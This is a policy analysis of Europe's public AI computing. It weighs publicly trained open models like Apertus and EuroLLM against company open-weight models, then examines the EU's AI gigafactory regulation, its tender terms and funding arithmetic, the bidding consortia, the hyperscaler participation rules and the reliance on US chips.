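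The independence argument is strong against closed services, which a provider can withdraw or change, but much weaker against open-weight models, because nobody can switch off a copy of Qwen or Llama that a ministry has already downloaded. Public training adds protection only if companies stop releasing good weights, or if a government needs to know what data a model was trained on. Because companies might stop, the trained staff are more valuable than any one model. The improvement between the two versions of Apertus is some evidence that the staff are learning. The 70B model went from 34% to 64% on MATH-500 and from 65% to 88% on IFEval, although the new pretraining took a quarter as many GPU hours as the original main run.

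The data argument is also partly right. Teo says that a fully open developer has to do without some data, which makes its models perform worse. Artificialy's Damiano Binaghi expects Apertus's copyright rules to reduce quality only slightly, and accepts this in return for control. Apertus's developers dropped only a small share of their English text because of website opt-outs, so the opt-outs probably explain little of the gap between Apertus and Llama.

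On present evidence, a public body that wants a general assistant, a programming tool or a research aid will get better results with an open-weight model from a large company. Public models make more sense for translation into smaller languages, for documents that need an auditable model, and for research into how models learn. EuroLLM's lead in the Baltic languages and Apertus's in Romansh are the clearest signs that public computing time produced something the market had not supplied.

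It is less clear whether training from scratch was the most efficient way to get this Romansh ability. Much of it came from targeted fine-tuning of the 8B Apertus model, which raised its chrF score in Sursilvan from 51 to 62. Before fine-tuning, Apertus had only a modest lead over Gemma 4 31B, which scored 46 without any such training. Fine-tuning Gemma on the same data would test this. If Gemma then scored higher, a ministry that cares only about translation would save millions of GPU hours by adapting existing weights, but it could not inspect the text they were trained on.

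## AI gigafactories and the plan for larger European machines

European teams can train medium-sized models on today's public machines, but not much larger ones. The EU plans to address this with a new kind of site, the AI gigafactory, which would have at least three times as many advanced chips as JUPITER. Companies would build and run each site and pay for most of it, while the EU and its member states would buy a share of the computing time. As of late November 2026, nobody has built one. EuroHPC JU opened the competition to choose the builders on 30 July and has since moved the deadline twice for each of the two groups of sites.

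### Regulation 2026/150

In February 2025 the EU announced a €20 billion fund for up to five gigafactories, according to Orru's Dow Jones report *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026*. An informal call for interest drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. EuroHPC JU's founding law gave it no legal basis for supporting such sites, so the Commission proposed changing that law in July 2025. The resulting *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) has been in force since 20 January 2026.

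The Council reasoned that even the most advanced AI Factories can develop "mainly middle-range AI models". It expected the next generation of frontier models to need three to four times as many of the best chips as the largest AI Factory has. Officials put the cost at €3–5 billion per site in a note written before the vote, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025). They concluded that industry would have to take a larger part than it does in EuroHPC JU's own machines.

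Under the regulation, the EU can either help buy the computers and own the corresponding part of them for at least five years, or promise in advance to buy computing time. Either way, its contribution can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure, and one or more participating states must at least match it. The consortium that builds the site pays for everything else, including the running costs. Buildings, general utilities and land preparation don't count towards the 17%. If an existing AI Factory grows into a gigafactory, the EU's earlier spending on it does count.

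The Council also raised the EU's maximum contribution to the EuroHPC JU for 2021–2027 from €3.08 billion to €4.12 billion. Some of the increase is for quantum research.

### Seven sites in two lots

For its first tender, EuroHPC JU chose to buy computing time. Its *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the sites into four medium (Lot 1) and three large (Lot 2), each built in two phases. The table counts chips in H100 equivalents, and its public funding totals assume that the states match the EU's contribution exactly.

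| | Medium site | Large site | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in Phase 1, at least | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Chips in Phase 2, at least | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money in Phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money in Phase 2, at most | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| EU and states, both phases, at most | €1 billion | €2 billion | €10 billion |

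The H100 is only a unit of comparison, because EuroHPC JU wants bidders to install the newest chips available. In peak speed, 40,000 H100s equal about 17,600 of Nvidia's B200s.

The Commission expects at least €20 billion from private investors on top of the €10 billion in the table, which gives the widely quoted total of €30 billion. Only Phase 1 is firm, however. On the day bidding opened, Stan (2026) noted in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the EU had committed only about €1 billion. With the states' matching share, the firm public money comes to about €2 billion, a fifth of the €10 billion. The EU's other €4 billion depends on its 2028–2034 budget, which is still under negotiation, and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC JU.

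If that money does not arrive, the sites may never become gigafactories in the legal sense. In Phase 1, a medium site would be about the size of JUPITER and a large one 1.7 times as big. The Council had in mind three to four times the size of JUPITER. Even if all seven sites reach their Phase 2 minimum, together they will have about half the estimated computing power of the largest private cluster in November 2026.

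### One large site through both phases

A consortium that wins a place in the large lot and signs its contract in mid-2027 would have up to 18 months to install at least 40,000 chips and pass a technical audit. Public payments would start only after the audit, around the end of 2028, and continue for five years. The EU would pay €200 million and the host state at least as much, so the site would earn at least €400 million from public customers, or €80 million a year.

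Pilz and colleagues estimate that the first Colossus cluster cost $7 billion for 200,000 chips, or $35,000 per chip including servers and networking. If Phase 1 pays roughly the same price, and dollars and euros are treated as equal, its hardware would cost about €1.4 billion. The 17% cap would then allow the EU to spend €238 million, so the fixed €200 million applies. Public payments would cover less than a third of the hardware cost and arrive after the consortium has bought it.

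Phase 2 begins when the EU has money for it. The consortium then has up to 12 months to reach 100,000 chips and 150 MW of power for computing. The EU's total spending over both phases is the lower of two amounts:

EU spending = min(€1 billion, 0.17 × cost of computing infrastructure)

To receive the full €1 billion, the consortium would have to spend €5.9 billion on computing infrastructure, more than the €4–5 billion that EuroHPC JU gives as the minimum cost of a whole gigafactory. At the Colossus price, 100,000 chips would cost €3.5 billion, and the EU could buy at most €595 million of computing time. The consortium would need about 170,000 chips to receive the full amount.

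The same calculation for all seven sites at their minimum size gives an EU total of about €3.6 billion instead of €5 billion. The underlying cost estimate is rough, and newer chips usually provide more computing power per euro, which would lower the total further. Consortia may also build far beyond the minimum, since EuroHPC JU sets no upper limit on size, but each would get no more than €1 billion from the EU.

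The contract lasts 6.5 years, so it would end at the end of 2033, when EuroHPC JU's legal basis also expires. A Phase 2 extension that opened in 2030 would receive public payments for only about four years, though the regulation provides for a longer term after a substantial upgrade.

### Buying hours instead of owning chips

At a gigafactory, public bodies will no longer own the machines but will be among the customers. EuroHPC JU describes itself as a "strategic anchor customer", whose advance commitment makes it easier for the consortium to borrow.

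The consortium will schedule public projects alongside commercial ones. For an exceptionally large job, such as training a large foundation model, public authorities can ask for a single undivided block of chips, which the consortium has to provide "on a best-efforts basis and to the extent possible". That is a weak promise for a team that needs thousands of chips for three months. The regulation makes a firmer commitment to EU-funded research projects, which are to have reserved capacity and priority in the queue. EuroHPC JU's Governing Board still has to write the detailed access rules.

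The consortium also bears the risk of late construction, because the authorities pay nothing until the site passes its audit, and it bears the loss if too few customers come. The authorities bear the risk of falling prices. Bidders must quote a price per hour for each type of chip for the whole contract, and computing usually gets cheaper over seven years. EuroHPC JU has partly protected itself by ruling that computing in Phase 2 may not cost more per unit of performance than the original bid. The authorities have no machine when the contract ends. If they had bought part of the hardware, they could have kept it or exchanged its remaining value for more computing time.

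Owning would probably also have given them more hours. Under the regulation, public owners get computing time in proportion to their share of the hardware cost. If the EU and a state had put €400 million into hardware costing €1.4 billion, they would have been entitled to 29% of the site's time, or about 100 million GPU hours a year. The consortium would have had to pay for the electricity and staff. At €2 an hour, the same money buys 40 million hours a year. Buying would provide as many hours as owning only if the price fell to €0.80 an hour, and an operator that has to repay its lenders is unlikely to offer that.

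Council negotiators knew about this difference. According to their 2025 note, they chose a formula for purchased time that allows for the operating costs of public use, to avoid burdening the consortium further. Private partners might not have joined if they had to run the public's share at their own expense.

### The hours open-model developers could get

EuroHPC JU will buy computing time in a fixed mix of three service layers. Layer 1 gives expert users direct control of the chips, Layer 2 adds ready-made software for training and adapting models, and Layer 3 offers finished AI services such as translation or document analysis. At a large site, 60% of the purchased time is for Layers 1 and 2, which a team training a model would use, and 40% is for Layer 3. At a medium site, the split is even. The authorities pay the Layer 2 price even when a team wants only Layer 1, as experienced model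 builders often do.

The number of hours depends on the prices in the winning bids. The table shows a large site in Phase 1, assuming that both groups of services cost the same and that the money is spread evenly over five years. The last column uses 200 TFLOP/s per chip, the cautious estimate from the Apertus runs.

| Price per GPU hour | All public hours a year | Share of the site | EU's hours for training | FLOP |
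|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | 80 million | 23% | 24 million | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| €2 | 40 million | 11% | 12 million | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| €3 | 27 million | 8% | 8 million | 5.8 × 10^24 |

The middle row is a reasonable guess, given 2025 cloud prices of $2–4 and the large discount that EuroHPC JU expects for a long commitment. In that case, the EU would get one and a half times EUROPA's likely award every year at one site. A run like Apertus 70B's, at a realistic 8.8 million GPU hours, would use about three-quarters of that yearly amount.

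Running such a job at full speed is more difficult. At €2 per hour, the combined training hours of the EU and the host state equal about 2,700 chips running all year, while the Apertus team used up to 4,096 at once. To match that, the consortium would have to lend public users chips meant for its commercial customers and take the hours back later. The best-efforts clause leaves this to the consortium's goodwill.

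Across all seven sites, public buyers would get about 200 million GPU hours a year at €2 each, roughly what JUPITER's chips could supply running continuously. The €2 billion of firm public money would therefore buy about as many GPU hours as a second JUPITER could supply in five years. At JUPITER's estimated cost of €1.10 per GPU hour, the same sum would pay for nearly twice as many hours on a public machine. For the higher price, Europe would get a much larger private capacity that might not otherwise exist, and newer chips that public centres don't have to procure themselves.

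The EU's training hours at the seven sites would total about 56 million a year, or 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about 8% of the estimated compute used for Grok 4. A large site with 100,000 chips and no other customers would need about 290 days for a run the size of Grok 4's. Phase 2 would therefore allow a company that rented most of a site to train at the scale of 2025 frontier models, but not a project that relied on public hours.

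The EU's share is free to use for broadly the same users as EuroHPC JU's own machines, plus scale-ups. The regulation also allows EuroHPC JU to give free time to European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models", chosen in an EU-wide competition, as EUROPA was. The winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. Member states can add hours of their own. But the Council reserved no minimum share for open models, so they will compete for time with every other public use, including the finished AI services in Layer 3.

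### Bidders and deadlines

The tender opened later and has stayed open longer than planned. The Commission first intended to launch it in December 2025. When the regulation took effect in January, the Commission promised a call in the first quarter (*EuroHPC Regulation amended to strengthen Europe’s AI and quantum capabilities*, 2026). The tender opened at the end of July.

| Date of change | Large sites: bids due | Medium sites: bids due |
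|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2026 (opening) | 12 November 2026 | 12 November 2026 |
| October 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| 5 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 4 February 2027 |
| Later in November 2026 | 30 December 2026 | 4 February 2027 |

The October extension followed a lack of bids. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026), a report from the news agency Europa Press, cited sources who said the Commission had received none by 22 October. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported the same that day, probably from the same agency. Having no bids three weeks before a deadline is weak evidence that nobody is interested, because companies rarely submit multibillion-euro proposals early, but it does suggest that some bidders had told Brussels they would not be ready.

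EuroHPC JU next extended the deadline for the medium lot so that all member states could complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), a notice updated on 5 November. It also told bidders that, for technical reasons, it would ignore all drafts and finished bids already in the submission system, and that they would have to start again under new links. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the latest extension, for the large lot, is meant to give bidders more time to prepare.

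Several groups have nevertheless said they will bid. The table draws on Infobae, TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* and Lupa.cz's Czech report *Sliby vs. realita*.

| Bidder | Who is involved | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish consortium | Spanish and Catalan governments, Telefónica, Banco Santander, ACS, Multiverse Computing | Preparing a bid for a large site |
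| AION | Orange, Iliad and others | Preparing a bid |
| AI Gigafactory Northern | Telia, Nokia, Nscale, Verda, Skeleton Technologies | Announced on 16 November |
| České Radiokomunikace (CRA) | Czech data-centre operator, with Bull as a partner | Preparing a bid, with state support |
| Deutsche Telekom | Possible partners not named | Undecided |
| Vodafone | Possibly with the builder Hochtief | Unconfirmed |

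The Nordic-Baltic group wants to spread its chips over Oulu in Finland, the Tallinn region in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a site in Sweden still to be chosen. It argues that this reduces dependence on any one place or supplier and gives it access to several sources of low-carbon energy. The tender rules would still require one of the four sites to reach 75,000 chips, and that site matters most to a model builder planning a single large run. EuroHPC JU would divide the EU's money according to the number of chips at each site, or equally among sites that reach full size.

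CRA has complained most openly about the delays. Jan Kavalírek, who handles regulation for its gigafactory project, told Lupa.cz that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional and that Europe had to invest instead of waiting for more paperwork. Lupa.cz also reported that public funding had halved from the €20 billion originally announced.

The Commission still expects to choose the winners early in 2027, according to El Derecho. TelecomTV gives the first half of the year, which looks more realistic because the medium lot is open until February. The first sites would then start work around the end of 2028.

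### The member states' reservations

All the member states voted for the regulation on 16 January 2026, but ten of them attached a statement, which the Council of the European Union published with the voting result. France, Germany, Spain, Poland, Sweden, Denmark, Czechia, Lithuania, Austria and the Netherlands supported the project and said they did not want to delay it. They complained that the Commission expected binding financial commitments within weeks but had not yet shown them drafts of the procurement agreement, the call or the hosting contract. They wanted time to check that the sites they paid for would meet their own technical, security and financing requirements.

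The Commission in effect gave them that time by opening the call several months after the planned date. By then, 18 states had signed the joint procurement agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. They include all of the ten that signed the statement except Austria and the Netherlands. Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, Romania and Slovenia had not signed the agreement either.

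These nine states have made no commitment under the tender, and a consortium could hardly plan a site in any of them, since it needs matching money from a government. Their researchers and start-ups can still apply for the EU's share of the computing hours. A Dutch university could train a model at a site in Spain even if the Dutch government had paid nothing towards the site beyond its normal contribution to the EU budget. The states that pay also get their own share of the hours.

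Signing the agreement did not settle the funding either. The regulation requires member states to commit their share before the call opens, but EuroHPC JU's November notice gave them more time, which suggests that some had not committed enough for the bids their companies were preparing. Governments could use leftover EU pandemic-recovery funds for gigafactories only if they transferred them to EuroHPC JU by 31 August 2026, a month after the call opened. Any that missed that date have to take the money from their national budgets.

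### American cloud companies as customers

Public authorities will buy perhaps a tenth of a site's time in Phase 1, so the consortium has to sell the rest. EuroHPC JU allows it to sign up hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, as anchor customers. Most hyperscalers are American. They can run their part of the site themselves and don't have to meet the general conditions on sovereignty, such as keeping all data within the EU.

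Open Future, a digital policy think tank, argues in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the companies with enough demand to make a gigafactory profitable are likely to include those whose hold on the European cloud market the policy is supposed to loosen. If an American hyperscaler rents most of a gigafactory, European public money will have reduced the financial risk of a site that mainly serves that company.

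In a March 2026 letter, two German AI associations, the KI Bundesverband (2026) and the Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz, urged EuroHPC JU to exclude any consortium in which a non-European hyperscaler held a dominant or controlling position. EuroHPC JU's rules only partly meet this request. Each bid needs a coordinator under EU control, which must lead the project in practice, and the body that operates the site must be established in a member state. Other partners can come from any OECD country. This seems looser than what Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in December 2025, which was that European companies would have to own the majority of each consortium. By then, OpenAI had expressed interest in joining some of the consortia.

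EuroHPC JU also has safeguards against dominant customers. The operator must screen all of the site's users, including those who come through a hyperscaler. A body of Commission and government representatives must approve any access agreement with a foreign entity that could threaten the EU's strategic interests, and any change of ownership that affects them. Bidders that start with a few big customers need a plan with dates for attracting more European customers. EuroHPC JU defines "control" broadly enough to include commercial and financial links, so a very large lease could in principle disqualify a coordinator.

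These rules could stop a hostile takeover or a suspicious user, but they don't limit how much of a site a hyperscaler may rent. A cap would have been simple to write and check. It would also have made the sites harder to finance, and the slow arrival of bids suggests that financing is already difficult.

### Whether anyone will fill the sites

The hyperscaler clause exists because European demand may be too small to fill the gigafactories. *Built for Purpose?* (2025), a study by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, found that only leading AI laboratories such as OpenAI, xAI and Google create workloads of the size gigafactories are designed for. Europe had one such company, Mistral, so the study considered it highly improbable that a single laboratory could fill a site, as happens in the United States and China. It instead examined a model in which many smaller customers share each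 site. Since then, Mistral has built up its own data centre near Paris, and Domyn has Colosseum.

Open Future adds that choosing such large sites is a bet on one kind of AI. If European companies and public bodies mostly adapt and run existing models, they could do so in smaller data centres closer to their users. Building the large sites first would push European AI towards the uses that suit those sites.

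Bidders point to customers they have signed or expect to serve. CRA has signed agreements with the German firm Polarise and with Multiverse Computing, which is also part of the Spanish bid. The two firms plan to take tens of megawatts between them, a substantial part of the 120 MW that a medium site must reach in Phase 2. Anders Olsson, the head of Telia Sweden, told TelecomTV that his customers' need for sovereign AI services was growing rapidly. Nokia's Mikko Hautala argued on security grounds, saying that Europe's AI ambitions "depend on infrastructure it can trust" (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

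All of these people are selling capacity. Deutsche Telekom would be selling it too but remains wary of the economics of the EU funding, so its hesitation carries more weight than the others' enthusiasm. The Commission responds that Europe can't wait for demand to appear. Virkkunen called access to computing power on this scale a "strategic necessity" as AI development accelerates. The tender gives some protection against overestimating demand, because EuroHPC JU asks bidders for evidence such as letters of intent and signed contracts, and the private partners lose the most money if the sites stand half empty.

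The public authorities could also lose out if a consortium has too few customers. It might fail before delivering all the hours, or ask for better terms when the Phase 2 contracts come up. Projects that had planned training runs around its site would then have to look for time elsewhere.

### American chips

The EU acknowledges that it depends on foreign chips. Virkkunen said in December 2025 that Europe unfortunately could not yet develop and make such chips itself and would buy them from outside, naming Nvidia as the leader. When the tender opened, the Commission announced letters of intent with the American suppliers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the winning consortia. The Brussels Times linked the letters to the EU's recent trade deal with the United States.

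Three suppliers are better than one, but all three are subject to US export policy. Chips that are already installed would keep working in a dispute, so the main risk is to the expansion. A large site has to add at least 60,000 H100 equivalents in Phase 2, more than half its total, probably around 2029 or 2030. Whether it can do so will depend on US export policy at that time, and a letter of intent does not bind the US government.

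The Commission hopes that large, predictable orders will encourage European companies to design processors and eventually make them in the EU, according to ITPro. EuroHPC JU only encourages bidders to introduce European chips by Phase 2, if they judge the chips ready, but it requires them to have a plan for a European-controlled set of cloud and AI programs, open-source as far as possible, that works within four years of the site's opening. The software goal is more achievable, since much of the software that AI developers use is already open.

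For now, gigafactories offer mostly legal independence. European law would govern the site, staff in the EU would run it, and data from its core operations would stay in the EU. These conditions would do more to protect a ministry's documents from foreign courts than to secure chip supplies.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

In April 2025 the Commission announced a separate proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, with the aim of at least tripling the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The Commission planned simpler permits for projects that use energy and water efficiently, and a common policy for the cloud services that public administrations buy, with secure EU-based providers for the most critical uses.

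Both parts matter to gigafactories. A consortium has 18 months to open its site, but permits and grid connections can easily take longer than that in several member states. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the act, so faster permits would come too late for most of Phase 1 but could help with the expansion. The purchasing policy might matter more. If ministries and hospitals had to place their most sensitive work with providers under EU control, gigafactories would gain European customers and need the hyperscalers less. Those customers would mostly run finished models, so the effect on the hours available for training is uncertain.

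According to Open Future's summary of the Commission's impact assessment for the act, operators often lease new space in European data centres to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because contracts with these companies bring a quicker return on investment. If the final act speeds up construction but does little about public purchasing, European operators will build more quickly for the same three companies.
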